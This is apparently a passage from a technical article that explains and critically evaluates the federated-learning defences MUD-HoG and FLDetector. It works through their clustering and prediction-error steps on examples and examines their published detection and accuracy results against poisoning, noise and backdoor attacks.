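The short history is a good choice for detecting noise attackers because a much longer window would average away most of their noise, and the lasting differences between honest clients' data would hide the rest. Suppose an honest client is typically at distance 1 from the median because of its data. A noise attacker with similar data would be about $\sqrt{1^2 + 1.15^2} = 1.53$ away after three rounds of averaging. After 100 rounds, its noise would be down to 0.2 and its distance to $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.2^2} = 1.02$, hardly different from the honest client's.

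The server looks for them with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that Ester, Kriegel and colleagues (1996) introduced in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise*. DBSCAN groups points that lie close together and doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance. It has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of points:

1. A point is a "core" point if at least the minimum number of points, including itself, lie within the radius around it.
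2. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster.
3. Any other point within the radius of a core point joins that core point's cluster.
4. The points that remain are outliers.

Gupta and colleagues chose DBSCAN because it gave the best results in their experiments, but they don't report the radius or the minimum number of points they used. They describe its output as two groups, one with most of the clients and a smaller one with the noise attackers and the unreliable clients.

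The smaller group is better understood as a set of outliers. In a model with many parameters, independent noise vectors are almost at right angles. If two attackers each have noise of length 1.15, they are about $\sqrt{2} \times 1.15 = 1.63$ apart, which is further than either is from the median. A radius large enough to join them would usually join them to the normal clients too.

In the example, DBSCAN uses a radius of 0.5 and a minimum of two points. The four normal clients are all within 0.2 of each other. Each label-flipper is 0.40 from normal client A, so both join the normal clients' cluster. The unreliable client is 0.57 from its nearest neighbour and the noise attacker is 2.43 from its nearest, so DBSCAN leaves both as outliers. The larger group therefore has six clients and the smaller has two.

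Next, the server has to separate noise attackers from unreliable clients. It recomputes the median using only the larger group and measures the Euclidean distance from that median to each client in the smaller group. It sorts these distances, finds the largest gap between two neighbouring values and puts the boundary $d_\phi$ in the middle of the gap. Everyone beyond the boundary is a noise attacker:

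$$d_{\text{Euc}}\left(\nabla_{\text{med}}^{\text{short}}, \nabla_i^{\text{short}}\right) > d_\phi$$

The new median in the example is (0.975, 0.05). The unreliable client is 0.67 away from it and the noise attacker is 2.95 away. The boundary is halfway between these two distances, at 1.81, so the server flags the noise attacker and keeps the unreliable client for the later steps.

The rule relies on deliberate noise being larger than the deviation caused by bad data. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the line between malicious and unreliable clients isn't clear-cut. An attacker who adds only a little noise could be classed as unreliable, but the smaller noise would also do less damage.

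The method uses Euclidean distance here because it separates noise attackers from unreliable clients more widely than cosine distance does. In the example, the noise attacker is 4.4 times as far from the median as the unreliable client by Euclidean distance, but only 2.5 times as far by cosine distance (1 minus the cosine). Cosine distance ignores the length of the vector, which provides most of the evidence against a noise attacker.

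### Step 3: targeted attackers

The label-flippers have passed both tests so far. Most of a label-flipper's data are correct, so most of its update is too. The update differs from a normal client's by a modest shift in the same direction every round. The server then uses the long history, where such a shift grows larger than the noise.

MUD-HoG divides the remaining clients with K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a fixed number of groups, $K$. To minimise the total squared distance between the points and their groups' centres, K-means starts with $K$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. MUD-HoG sets $K = 2$ and flags every client in the smaller group as a targeted attacker.

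Seven clients are left in the example. K-means puts the two label-flippers in one group, centred at (9.5, −4), and the four normal clients and the unreliable client in the other, centred at (9.6, 1.4). The server flags the smaller group, so it catches both label-flippers.

The result would have been much less reliable with short histories. The table gives the total squared distance, which K-means is designed to minimize, for two ways of dividing the seven clients.

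| Smaller group | Short histories | Long histories |
|---|---|---|
| The two label-flippers | 0.368 | 10.4 |
| The unreliable client | 0.377 | 37.7 |

With short histories, the two divisions are almost equally good. If noise had put the unreliable client at (0.6, 0.7) instead of (0.6, 0.6), the best division would have isolated it, and the server would have expelled an honest client and kept both attackers. With long histories, the correct division is clearly better because some of the unreliable client's deviation has averaged out. The label-flippers are no further from the normal clients in relative terms, since both histories grew by a factor of ten.

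This step depends on the earlier ones having removed the sign-flipper. If it were still present, its long history would be about (−10, −1), roughly 20 units from the normal clients. K-means would put the sign-flipper in a group of its own and leave the label-flippers with all the other clients.

K-means compares lengths as well as directions, which can lead the server to flag an honest client. Fung and colleagues preferred cosine similarity for FoolsGold partly because the length of an honest update depends on settings such as the client's learning rate, which the server may not control. Suppose normal client B trained with a higher learning rate, so that all its updates were twice as long and its long history was (20, 4). It would pass the first two steps, but K-means would then isolate it from the other six clients. The server would flag client B as a targeted attacker and miss both label-flippers,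 even though the direction of client B's updates had not changed.

A later application of MUD-HoG, *Federated Learning for Defect Detection in Additive Manufacturing* (Ahmmed, Isanaka and colleagues, 2025), keeps the definitions of the short and long histories but does use direction, comparing clients' updates by cosine similarity. It simulates five factories that jointly train a model to recognise faults in metal 3D printing. One factory labels 90% of its normal examples as a fault called "No Powder".

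### Step 4: unreliable clients

The server has now removed everyone it considers malicious. It recomputes the median of the short histories from the remaining clients and calculates each client's cosine with it. As in step 2, it sorts the values and puts a new boundary $d_\phi$ in the middle of the largest gap. A client is unreliable if

$$d_{\cos}\left(\nabla_{\text{med}}^{\text{short}}, \nabla_i^{\text{short}}\right) < d_\phi$$

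The sign is the opposite of the one in step 2 because a lower cosine means a larger difference.

In the example, the median of the last five clients is (1.0, 0.1). The normal clients have cosines between 0.995 and 1.000, and the unreliable client has 0.774. The boundary is at 0.885, so the server marks only the unreliable client. It keeps this client's updates but gives them less weight.

Gupta and colleagues say they chose the cosine here because it worked best. A plausible reason is that an unreliable client may train on less data than the others and so send shorter updates, which would affect Euclidean distance regardless of the quality of its images.

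The short history also suits this step better than the long one. With long histories, the unreliable client's cosine would be 0.967 and the gap would be about an eighth as wide. The averaging that kept that client out of the attackers' group in step 3 would make it hard to tell from a normal client here.

### When one of the groups is empty

The example includes at least one client of every kind. The operator of a real server doesn't know whether it is under attack, and the last three steps can flag clients even if none are malicious or unreliable. Only the test for sign-flippers uses a fixed limit, so every client can pass it.

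Suppose the example had no label-flippers but was otherwise the same. The first two steps would still remove the sign-flipper and the noise attacker. K-means would then have to divide the four normal clients and the unreliable client into two groups. The best division puts the unreliable client in a group by itself, so the server would flag it as a targeted attacker, which is the mistake MUD-HoG is meant to avoid.

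The gap rule has the same problem. If the smaller group in step 2 contains two unreliable clients at different distances and no attacker, the one further away is always beyond the midpoint, so the server flags it as a noise attacker. If the group contains a single client, there is no gap, and Gupta and colleagues don't say what the server should do. In step 4, if only the four normal clients were left, the largest gap would be between cosines of 0.9952 and 0.9999. The server would mark normal clients A and B as unreliable because of a difference in angle of about five degrees. This mistake does less harm than the others because the server still uses their updates.

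One remedy is to check whether there are two groups before dividing the clients, as Zhang and colleagues' method, *FLDetector*, does. According to *FedSECA* (2024), the server first estimates the number of clusters with the gap statistic, and runs K-means with two clusters only if the estimate is more than one. The gap statistic measures how much more tightly the data cluster than data without groups would. MUD-HoG could use the same check in step 3, although that wouldn't help if the only client that stands out is an unreliable one.

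Two groups can also be too few. *FLAME* (2021) criticises earlier defences that always form two clusters and remove the smaller one. If attackers plant different backdoors, their models may differ so much that some end up in the same cluster as the honest ones. *FLAME* instead uses HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that determines the number of clusters from the data and can treat several kinds of poisoned model as outliers. Two-cluster defences should have the same weakness against label-flippers with different aims. If one attacker turns 1s into 7s and another turns 4s into 9s, their long histories need not be close together, and the smaller cluster may contain only one of the attackers.

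### What MUD-HoG assumes

The server doesn't need to know the number of attackers, whereas Krum has to be told how many to tolerate. But Gupta and colleagues make three assumptions about them:

- An attacker can change its own data and updates, but not those of other clients or the server's algorithm.
- Malicious clients are fewer than normal and unreliable clients combined.
- Malicious clients attack in every round.

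Step 1 shows most clearly why attackers must be a minority. If most clients flipped their signs, the median would flip too, and the server would flag the honest clients.

Step 3 removes the smaller cluster, which works if K-means separates the targeted attackers from the honest clients and the attackers are fewer. Gupta and colleagues justify the removal by a stronger assumption, that normal clients make up more than half of all clients. Neither their hardest test nor the example satisfies this assumption. Of the test's 40 clients, 19 are malicious and 4 are unreliable, which leaves 17 normal clients, or 42.5%. The example has four normal clients out of nine. Step 3 can still work in the hardest test if the first two steps have worked, because there are 8 label-flippers and 21 honest clients.

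The third assumption, that attackers attack in every round, keeps an attacker's short history from looking like an honest client's and lets the attacker's shift accumulate in the long history. Gupta and colleagues also suggest that the long history can catch targeted attackers who behave well in some rounds. That is reasonable if they attack often enough, but it goes beyond the assumption.

### When a flag becomes firm

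The server doesn't act on the first sign of malice. A flag becomes firm only if the server detects the client in two consecutive rounds. Detection starts in round 3, once there are enough updates to fill the window, so the first firm flags can come in round 4. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the server did flag sign-flippers and noise attackers that early. (Their pseudocode starts the detection loop in round 4, which would make round 5 the earliest, so anyone reimplementing the method has to choose.)

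Requiring two detections in a row reduces false alarms, but the reduction is limited because consecutive short histories share two of their three updates. A client flagged by chance in one round is therefore more likely to be flagged again in the next. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the server flags a client whose short history is more than 2 standard deviations too high in some direction. The chance of a false alarm in a single round is 2.3%. The chance of two in a row is about 0.7%, compared with 0.05% if the rounds were independent.

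The rule adds very little for targeted attackers, because each round's long history contains every update in the previous round's history plus one new one. After ten rounds, the noise in two consecutive long histories has a correlation of about 0.95, so the second detection almost repeats the first. The rule also doesn't protect an honest client whose unusual data make it stand out in every round.

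## How well did sorting by short and long histories work in tests?

Gupta and colleagues tested MUD-HoG on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes. They divided each dataset among 40 clients with a Dirichlet concentration of 0.9 and trained for 40 rounds. In each round, a client made four passes through its data. An unreliable client's update counted at half its normal weight.

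There were two series of six tests on each dataset. In one series, the targeted attackers relabelled a single class, turning 1s into 7s or trousers into sneakers. In the other, they relabelled three classes as one. Every test also included sign-flippers, noise attackers and unreliable clients, in the same numbers for both series:

| Malicious clients | Sign-flippers | Noise attackers | Label-flippers | Unreliable | Normal |
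|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (12.5%) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 34 |
| 8 (20%) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| 11 (27.5%) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 26 |
| 14 (35%) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 22 |
| 17 (42.5%) | 5 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 19 |
| 19 (47.5%) | 5 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 17 |

The tests compared MUD-HoG with plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median, GeoMed (which uses the geometric median), Krum, Multi-Krum and FoolsGold. None of these six methods sorts clients into types, so the tests can show whether MUD-HoG protects the model better than they do, but not whether it finds attackers better than another detector would.

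### Accuracy

MUD-HoG had the highest accuracy in all the tests. The table shows, in percentage points, how much accuracy MUD-HoG and GeoMed lost between the lowest and highest attack levels, and MUD-HoG's largest lead over the second-best method.

| Dataset and classes relabelled | MUD-HoG's loss | GeoMed's loss | MUD-HoG's largest lead | Second-best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one class | 0.50 | 9.33 | 1.28 | Multi-Krum |
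| MNIST, three classes | 0.56 | 12.39 | 1.12 | Multi-Krum |
| Fashion-MNIST, one class | 0.72 | 10.52 | 0.65 | Median |
| Fashion-MNIST, three classes | 1.50 | 13.21 | 1.47 | Median |

GeoMed kept up with MUD-HoG at low attack levels but fell behind at high ones, which on MNIST meant more than 35% malicious clients. Multi-Krum on MNIST and the median on Fashion-MNIST were stronger competitors, staying within 1.5 points of MUD-HoG without keeping any history. Gupta and colleagues don't say whether they repeated the tests with different random seeds, so leads of about one point are weak evidence that the ranking would hold in another run.

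A small difference in overall accuracy can still matter in a targeted attack. Both datasets have ten classes of roughly equal size, so a lead of 1.47 points could mean that the rival method gets about 15% more of the images in a single class wrong and does equally well on the others. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues also looked at individual classes in a test with 42.5% malicious clients, where the attackers relabelled three classes as class 7. They measured two things:

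- The precision of class 7 is the share of images the model assigns to class 7 that really belong there.
- The recall of class 2 is the share of images from class 2 that the model recognises.

MUD-HoG did best on both. Multi-Krum and FoolsGold had fairly good precision, while plain averaging, GeoMed, the median and Krum did badly and fluctuated from round to round. With plain averaging on Fashion-MNIST, the final model classified 940 pictures of trousers, nearly all of them, as sneakers.

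### What the detection ratio measures

For the tests with 27.5% malicious clients, Gupta and colleagues report how many clients of each kind the server detected. If $C_x$ is the set of clients of one kind and $T$ the number of rounds, the detection ratio is

$$r = \frac{1}{T\,|C_x|}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\sum_{i\in C_x}\mathbb{1}(\text{client } i \text{ detected in round } \tau)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. They also give the round in which the server first detected each kind:

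| Kind of client | MNIST: first round, ratio | Fashion-MNIST: first round, ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-flippers | 4, 90% | 4, 90% |
| Noise attackers | 4, 90% | 4, 90% |
| Label-flippers, one class | 5, 87.5% | 6, 85% |
| Label-flippers, three classes | 4, 90% | 6, 85% |
| Unreliable clients | 5, 87.5% | 6, 85% |

A ratio of 85% looks as if the server missed some of the clients, but it didn't. Every ratio in the table equals 40 minus the first round of detection, divided by 40:

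$$\frac{40-4}{40} = 90\%, \qquad \frac{40-5}{40} = 87.5\%, \qquad \frac{40-6}{40} = 85\%$$

This can only happen if the server detected all the clients of that kind in the same round and kept detecting them in every later round. If it had detected one of the five label-flippers on MNIST a round later than the others, the ratio would have been 87.0%. The differences between the ratios therefore reflect a delay of one or two rounds, and 90% is the highest possible score.

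The overall ratio follows from the same numbers. With three sign-flippers, three noise attackers and five label-flippers on MNIST, it is

$$\frac{3 \times 90 + 3 \times 90 + 5 \times 87.5}{11} = 88.9\%$$

which matches the published figure.

Rounds 4 to 40 make up 37 of 40 rounds, or 92.5%, rather than the published 90%. The 90% makes sense if the numbering starts at 0, so that "round 4" is the fifth round. That would also agree with the pseudocode, in which the fifth round is the earliest that a client can be detected twice in a row.

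Finding every attacker by the sixth or seventh round is a good result, but these figures cover only one of the six attack levels. Gupta and colleagues say that MUD-HoG detects malicious clients when they make up as much as 47.5% of all clients. Above 27.5%, the evidence is the model's accuracy, which doesn't show which clients the server removed.

### Honest clients flagged by mistake

Gupta and colleagues don't report a false positive rate for clients. The detection ratio is not a substitute for it, and neither are their precision and recall for image classes.

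The ratios for unreliable clients partly answer the question. MUD-HoG gives each client one label per round, so a client it correctly labels as unreliable isn't also labelled malicious. In the tests with 27.5% malicious clients, the server therefore kept all three unreliable clients from the round it first detected them onward. It isn't known what happened to the 26 normal clients.

The model's high accuracy also doesn't show whether the server expelled normal clients by mistake. With a Dirichlet concentration of 0.9, most clients have images from several classes, so the server could probably expel a number of normal clients before accuracy fell noticeably. Such mistakes would reduce accuracy more if the data were more strongly skewed.

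Every test also included every kind of attacker. Even the easiest had three label-flippers, so the tests don't show how often the server flags honest clients when there are no attackers for K-means to find. In the earlier example, the server flagged the unreliable client once the label-flippers were gone.

Requiring two detections in a row doesn't prevent this. Suppose that, after ten rounds, the unreliable client in that example starts sending normal updates of (1.0, 0.1), while the four normal clients continue as before. The table shows how K-means would best divide these five clients.

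| Updates in the long history | Unreliable client's long history | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (8, 3) | Unreliable client |
| 11 | (9, 3.1) | Unreliable client |
| 12 | (10, 3.2) | Normal clients A and D |
| 13 | (11, 3.3) | Normal clients A and D |

After 11 updates, the server has flagged the unreliable client twice in a row, which confirms the flag, although the client's latest update was normal. The client's deviation then stays the same size while the lasting differences between the normal clients keep growing. After 12 updates, the best division puts normal clients A and D in the smaller cluster, and one round later the server has flagged them twice in a row too. (This follows the pseudocode, in which the server clusters everyone except untargeted attackers in every round.) Requiring two flags in a row helps when a client is in the smaller cluster once by chance, but here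 each mistake lasts two rounds.

The pseudocode replaces the list of targeted attackers every round, so an honest client put on that list by mistake can come off it. But it never removes clients from the list of sign-flippers and noise attackers, so an honest client on that list stays there for the rest of training.

Other detectors also misjudge honest clients when nobody attacks. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), which proposes a rival method, tested *FLAME* and *FLDetector* without attackers. The two detectors recognised only half of the honest clients, even though neither always forces the clients into two clusters.

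### Later tests of MUD-HoG

Rahman, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2025) ran MUD-HoG again in *Detecting Untargeted Attacks and Mitigating Unreliable Updates in Federated Learning* to compare it with MineDetect, their own method for networks of sensors in mines. Like Gupta and colleagues, they used 40 clients, a Dirichlet concentration of 0.9 and the same neural networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Twelve clients were malicious, and the attacks were sign-flipping and additive noise. They added a third dataset, for predicting the risk of rockbursts, which are sudden failures of rock in deep mines. It has four risk levels and only 1,000 examples, some of them synthetic.

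The table gives the final accuracy in per cent, after 10 rounds for the image datasets and 20 for the rockburst data.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Rockburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineDetect | 97.27 | 82.18 | 73.5 |
| MUD-HoG | 97.05 | 84.10 | 71.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 97.23 | 82.19 | 62.5 |
| GeoMed | 97.13 | 83.92 | 68.0 |
| Krum | 91.44 | 10.00 | 25.0 |

MUD-HoG ranked first on Fashion-MNIST, second on the rockburst data and fourth on MNIST, where the top four methods were within 0.22 points of each other. This only weakly contradicts the original results, because just 30% of the clients were malicious, and at that level Gupta and colleagues had also found GeoMed about as good as MUD-HoG on MNIST.

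The delay before detection lowered MUD-HoG's accuracy in early rounds, because it uses plain averaging until it has enough history. After one round on MNIST, its accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 75.6% for Multi-Krum. The difference had almost disappeared by round 5, when MUD-HoG reached 95.4% and Multi-Krum 95.6%.

Rahman and colleagues also list which clients each method flagged, which the original paper doesn't. On MNIST, MUD-HoG flagged all three sign-flippers from round 4 onwards, along with clients 2, 18 and 20. They report a false positive rate of 8.1%, or 3 of the 37 clients that weren't sign-flippers. They list the unreliable clients on MNIST as 2, 18, 20 and 37, so the server had labelled three of the four as malicious. On the rockburst data, MUD-HoG flagged all four sign-flippers and clients 2, 18, 20 and 37, for a reported false positive rate of 11.1%.

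The overall rate of false alarms was low, but they were unevenly distributed. The flagged clients were also the same in every round from 4 to 10. The server may never have removed anyone from its list, as in the pseudocode, or the same clients may have failed the test each time.

Rahman and colleagues' results may differ from the original results partly because they simulated unreliable clients by adding random noise to the clients' data instead of blurring images. They also trained on MNIST with a momentum of 0.9, compared with 0.5 in the original.

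However, the tables of results are inconsistent. In one table, MUD-HoG labels clients 18 and 20 as sign-flippers, but in another it labels them as unreliable in the same rounds. It correctly identifies clients 24, 25 and 26 as noise attackers in one table but labels them as unreliable in another. MUD-HoG gives each client only one label, so the tables can't all describe the same run of the full method. If MUD-HoG did mistake the noise attackers for unreliable clients, they would have kept half their influence on the model.

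MineDetect had fewer false alarms, but it missed some attackers. In the last of the ten rounds shown for the rockburst data, it found only two of the four sign-flippers and flagged two other clients by mistake. MUD-HoG found all four in every round from round 4 onwards. Rahman and colleagues compare only false positive rates, which don't count missed attackers.

Forced clusters may also have affected the accuracy tests. If those tests contained only untargeted attackers and used all of MUD-HoG's steps, then with no label-flippers present, K-means would have flagged other clients instead. Rahman and colleagues don't report the results of the K-means step.

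Ahmmed and colleagues' study of five factories isn't really a test of MUD-HoG, because the server compared updates from a single round of training and so had no history to use. Some of its accuracy results are still encouraging. Accuracy rose from 35.07% with all five factories to 98.05% after the server excluded the label-flipper and one honest factory. The honest factory's own model was only 50.33% accurate, so the factory may have looked unusual because its data were difficult.

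These studies aren't fully independent of the original either. Ahmmed and colleagues work at the Missouri University of Science and Technology, as do most of the Rahman paper's authors. Three of MUD-HoG's four authors worked there too.

### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Gupta and colleagues say that MUD-HoG may miss stealthy or highly strategic targeted attackers, and that they didn't design it to stop backdoors. They leave to future work the problem of clients that change their type of attack or switch between honest and malicious behaviour. They don't prove that training converges, but they offer as evidence that the model's loss levelled off within 40 rounds, even when 42.5% of clients were malicious.

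Later work supports their caution about strategic attackers. Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report in *When Clients Are Orchestrated* that coordinated attackers reduced MNIST accuracy from 92.62% to 9.22% while the server was using MUD-HoG.

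## Can the server predict what an honest client will send?

MUD-HoG and the other methods so far compare clients with one another, so an honest client with unusual data always risks standing out. The server can instead compare each client with its own past. It can use the client's last update and the change in the model since then to predict the next update, then measure how far off the prediction was. Zhang and colleagues built FLDetector on this idea. An honest client's updates should be predictable because they follow from its data and the current model, while updates that an attacker makes up don't follow from its earlier ones in the same way.

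### Predicting an update from the previous one

Suppose a client takes one step of gradient descent per round, so that its update is the gradient of its loss at the current model. When the model moves, the gradient changes by an amount that depends on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. By the mean value theorem,

$$\nabla_{\tau,i} = \nabla_{\tau-1,i} + H_{\tau,i}\,(w_\tau - w_{\tau-1})$$

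where $H_{\tau,i}$ is client $i$'s Hessian averaged along the straight line between the two models. The equation is exact for any data, as long as the loss is smooth. The server can't calculate $H_{\tau,i}$ because it doesn't have the data, so it uses an estimate $\hat H_\tau$ and predicts

$$\hat\nabla_{\tau,i} = \nabla_{\tau-1,i} + \hat H_\tau\,(w_\tau - w_{\tau-1})$$

With a single parameter, the Hessian is a number. Suppose an honest client's loss is $w^2$, which has its minimum at 0, a gradient of $2w$ and a Hessian of 2. If the model moves from 1.0 to 0.9 and the server has estimated the Hessian correctly, the server predicts that every client's update will change by 2 × (−0.1) = −0.2. The table compares this client with some others.

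| Client | Previous update | Prediction | New update | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, minimum at 0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Honest, minimum at 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Honest, minimum at 0 but curvature 3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Sign-flipper | −2.0 | −2.2 | −1.8 | 0.4 |
| Honest until now, then flips its sign | 2.0 | 1.8 | −1.8 | 3.6 |
| Multiplies its updates by 100 | 200 | 199.8 | 180 | 19.8 |

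The second client has different data, which a different model would fit better, but its prediction error is still zero. Its lasting offset, $b_i$ in the earlier notation, is part of both updates and cancels when the server subtracts one from the other. In SafeguardSGD, this client's sum would drift away from the others, but its zero error gives FLDetector no grounds for flagging it.

The server catches the sign-flipper because the attack also reverses the change between rounds. The sign-flipper's update rises by 0.2 when the server predicts a fall of 0.2. The prediction error is therefore 0.4, twice the change in the honest gradient, and it is smaller when the model moves less.

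The client with a curvature of 3 is honest but still has an error, because the server uses the same estimate for every client. If this client's curvature were 6, its error would be 0.4, the same as the sign-flipper's.

### One curvature estimate for all clients

The server estimates the curvature from how the combined update changed in earlier rounds. With one parameter, it divides the change in the combined update by the change in the model. If the model moved from 1.1 to 1.0 and the combined update fell from 2.2 to 2.0, the curvature is 0.2/0.1 = 2.

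With many parameters, the full Hessian is too large to store. For the network of 1,663,370 parameters mentioned earlier, it would have about 2.8 trillion entries. FLDetector uses L-BFGS, a standard method from numerical optimisation, to calculate the product $\hat H_\tau(w_\tau - w_{\tau-1})$ without storing the matrix. L-BFGS calculates it from the last $N$ changes in the model and the last $N$ changes in the combined update. The server needs only this one vector per round, which it adds to each client's previous update. Zhang and colleagues use $N = 10$.

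Attackers can distort the estimate because their updates are part of the combined update. Suppose a share $\delta$ of the clients flip their signs, all clients have the same data, and the server uses plain averaging. The average is then $1-2\delta$ times the honest gradient, and the estimated curvature shrinks by the same factor. If the honest gradient changes by $c$ between rounds, the errors become

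$$\text{honest client: } 2\delta c, \qquad \text{sign-flipper: } 2(1-\delta)c$$

In the example, $c = 0.2$. With 28% sign-flippers, an honest client's error is 0.11 and a sign-flipper's is 0.29, so the server can still tell them apart. At 50% the errors are equal, and above 50% honest clients have larger errors than sign-flippers. A robust aggregation rule reduces the distortion by limiting the attackers' contribution to the combined update.

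### From prediction errors to flagged clients

In each round, the server measures the Euclidean distance $d_{\tau,i}$ between each client's predicted and actual updates and divides it by the sum of all clients' distances. The suspicion score is the average of this share over the last $N$ rounds:

$$s_{\tau,i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=0}^{N-1}\frac{d_{\tau-r,i}}{\sum_{j} d_{\tau-r,j}}$$

Dividing by the sum prevents rounds with large model changes from dominating the score. It also makes the scores relative, so with 100 clients they always average 0.01. In the example with 28 sign-flippers, an honest client would score 0.007 and a sign-flipper 0.018.

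Averaging over ten rounds makes the scores steadier, but it doesn't remove noise as averaging the updates themselves would, because distances are never negative and so can't cancel out. If each update has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per parameter, the noise in the difference between two updates has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. An honest client with unusually noisy updates would therefore keep a high score however many rounds were averaged.

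Some client always has the highest score, so the server needs a way to decide whether there is anyone to flag. It uses the gap statistic for this:

1. It rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. For each number of clusters $k$ from 1 to 10, it runs K-means and adds up the squared distances between the scores and their cluster centres. Call this total $V_k$.
3. It does the same for 20 sets of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and calculates the gap, which is the average of $\ln V_k$ for the random sets minus $\ln V_k$ for the real scores.
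4. It chooses the smallest $k$ whose gap is at least as large as the gap for $k+1$, with a small allowance for randomness in the comparison sets.

If the result is more than one, the server uses K-means to divide the clients into exactly two clusters and flags every client in the cluster with the higher average score.

The table shows approximate totals for 100 clients in two made-up cases. In the first, 28 attackers score close to 1 and 72 honest clients score close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group. In the second, all the clients are honest and the rescaled scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.2.

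| Clusters | Random numbers | 28 attackers | No attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 20.4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

When attackers are present, the gap rises from −0.9 for one cluster to 2.1 for two, so the server looks for attackers. Without attackers, the gap falls from 0.7 to 0.4, so the server flags no clients.

This check can still go wrong, because the gap statistic detects groups of scores whether or not the clients in them are malicious. If a few honest clients had much noisier updates than the rest, their scores could form a group of their own. The server runs the test in every round, and the first time it flags anyone, it expels them and restarts training, so one false alarm in hundreds of rounds is enough to lose honest clients.

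### What the theorem covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that an honest client's expected suspicion score is lower than a malicious client's in every round. They assume the following:

- All clients' data are IID.
- The server uses plain averaging.
- Each malicious client sends the reverse of its true update in every round.
- No client's gradient changes more than $L$ times as fast as the parameters.
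- The learning rate is below $1/((N+2)L)$.

In the scalar example $L$ is 2, so with a ten-round window the learning rate would have to be below about 0.042.

The theorem compares expected scores, but it doesn't give the size of the gap between them or the number of clients the server will misclassify. The IID assumption also excludes the honest clients that are hardest to protect.

The published proof also covers a different attacker from the one in the theorem. The step that calculates the malicious client's error reverses only the new update and leaves the previous one honest. This corresponds to the client in the table that has just started flipping the sign of its updates, which has an error of 3.6. A client that flips the sign in every round has an error of only 0.4.

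The conclusion can still hold for a client that flips the sign of its gradient every round, but for a different reason. Let $a$ be the actual change in the honest gradient and $b$ the change the server predicts. An honest client's prediction error is $\lVert a-b\rVert$, and a sign-flipper's is $\lVert a+b\rVert$. The sign-flipper's error is larger whenever the angle between $a$ and $b$ is less than 90°, so the server's curvature estimate must be at least roughly right.

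### How FLDetector performed

Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters in 62 classes, grouped by writer, and each of 300 writers served as a client. In each dataset, 28% of the clients were malicious (84 on FEMNIST), except in experiments that varied the number of attackers. The caption of the FEMNIST results gives 28 attackers, but the published rates are consistent only with 84. All clients took part in every round, and detection began in round 50 because the first few dozen rounds can be unstable.

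There were four attacks. The untargeted one, from Fang and colleagues, calculates the malicious updates that push the combined update as far as possible from what it would have been without them. The other three were backdoors: the scaling attack, the distributed backdoor attack and A Little is Enough. In the scaling attack, the attackers train on images with a trigger and then multiply their updates by 100. The distributed backdoor attack splits the trigger into four parts and gives each part to a different group of attackers.

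The table gives the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate, both in per cent, for plain averaging and for the coordinate-wise median.

| Attack | FEMNIST, average | FEMNIST, median | MNIST, average | MNIST, median | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 18 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Scaling | 20 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 22 / 11 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 14 | 0 / 0 |
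| Distributed backdoor | 11 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 15 / 11 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 11 | 0 / 0 |
| A Little is Enough | 10 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 36 | 15 / 7 |

On FEMNIST, FLDetector caught every attacker in all 16 combinations of attack and aggregation rule, with a detection accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00. The rules included Krum and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. When the server used a robust rule, FLDetector's only errors on FEMNIST were false positives, at a rate of 3%, for the trimmed mean under the scaling attack.

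With plain averaging, the server wrongly expelled many more honest clients. On FEMNIST, the false positive rate was 20%, or about 43 of 216 honest writers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that robust rules give a better estimate of the Hessian, which agrees with the calculation for sign-flippers above.

A Little is Enough on CIFAR-10 was the hardest case. The server missed 10 of the 28 attackers with plain averaging, and even with the median it flagged about 11 honest clients. Krum also missed a few attackers on MNIST, 7% of them in the scaling attack and probably 11% in the distributed backdoor attack. (The published rate for the latter is 100%, but that can't be right with a detection accuracy of 0.97.)

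With median aggregation, removing the flagged clients raised accuracy under the untargeted attack from 27.8% to 65.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.3% to 63.2% on FEMNIST, close to the 65.8% and 64.4% reached by training on only the honest clients. The backdoor from A Little is Enough worked on 95.2% of CIFAR-10 images with the trigger before the removal and on 1.8% after it, even though the server missed two attackers.

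With plain averaging, a few missed attackers were enough to plant a backdoor. On MNIST, the server removed 25 of the 28 attackers in the scaling and distributed backdoor tests, but both backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. The median stopped these two attacks on MNIST without detection, so adding FLDetector gave no further benefit there.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how many attackers the method can handle on CIFAR-10, using the median. Detection accuracy began to fall when more than about 30 of the 100 clients were malicious for the untargeted attack, and more than 20 for A Little is Enough. Accuracy also fell when the data were skewed beyond a certain point, which again depended on the attack.

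### Does the Hessian term matter?

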